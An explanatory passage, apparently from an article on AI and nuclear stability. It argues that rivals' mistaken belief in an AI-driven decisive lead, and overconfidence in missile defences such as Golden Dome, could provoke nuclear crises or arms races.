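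|---|---|---|
| The lead is decisive | They make a deal, give in or attack first | They refuse to give in and may lose a war they thought they had deterred |
| The lead is not decisive | They may attack first, or put nuclear forces on alert, for no good reason | Deterrence works as before |

The leading country could also overestimate its missile defences. It might then take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid, and discover the mistake only during a nuclear attack.

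A decisive lead over a nuclear power by the end of 2030 looks very unlikely. It would require superintelligence within about two years, and then a success against submarines, command systems or missiles that no present programme is close to achieving. It would take much less for a rival government to believe that such a lead existed, perhaps an alarming intelligence report and an adviser who takes it seriously. If, for illustration, the chance of a decisive lead by then were 3 per cent and the chance that a rival government believed in one were 15 per cent, at least four out of five such beliefs would be false.

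Missile defence already gives rivals a reason to build more weapons. The Congressional Budget Office says the strategic consequences of a shield depend on how an adversary perceives it and responds, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The American Physical Society points out that a shield against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but gives rivals a reason to arm straight away. Russia and China can't assume that Golden Dome will fail, so they may expand their arsenals to defeat it even if Congress never pays for it.

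It is hard to tell from leaders' statements how many now believe that a lead in AI would be decisive. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such statements are easy to make, and neither shows that a president would risk a nuclear crisis over a data centre. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they worry that American talk of a race could change that.
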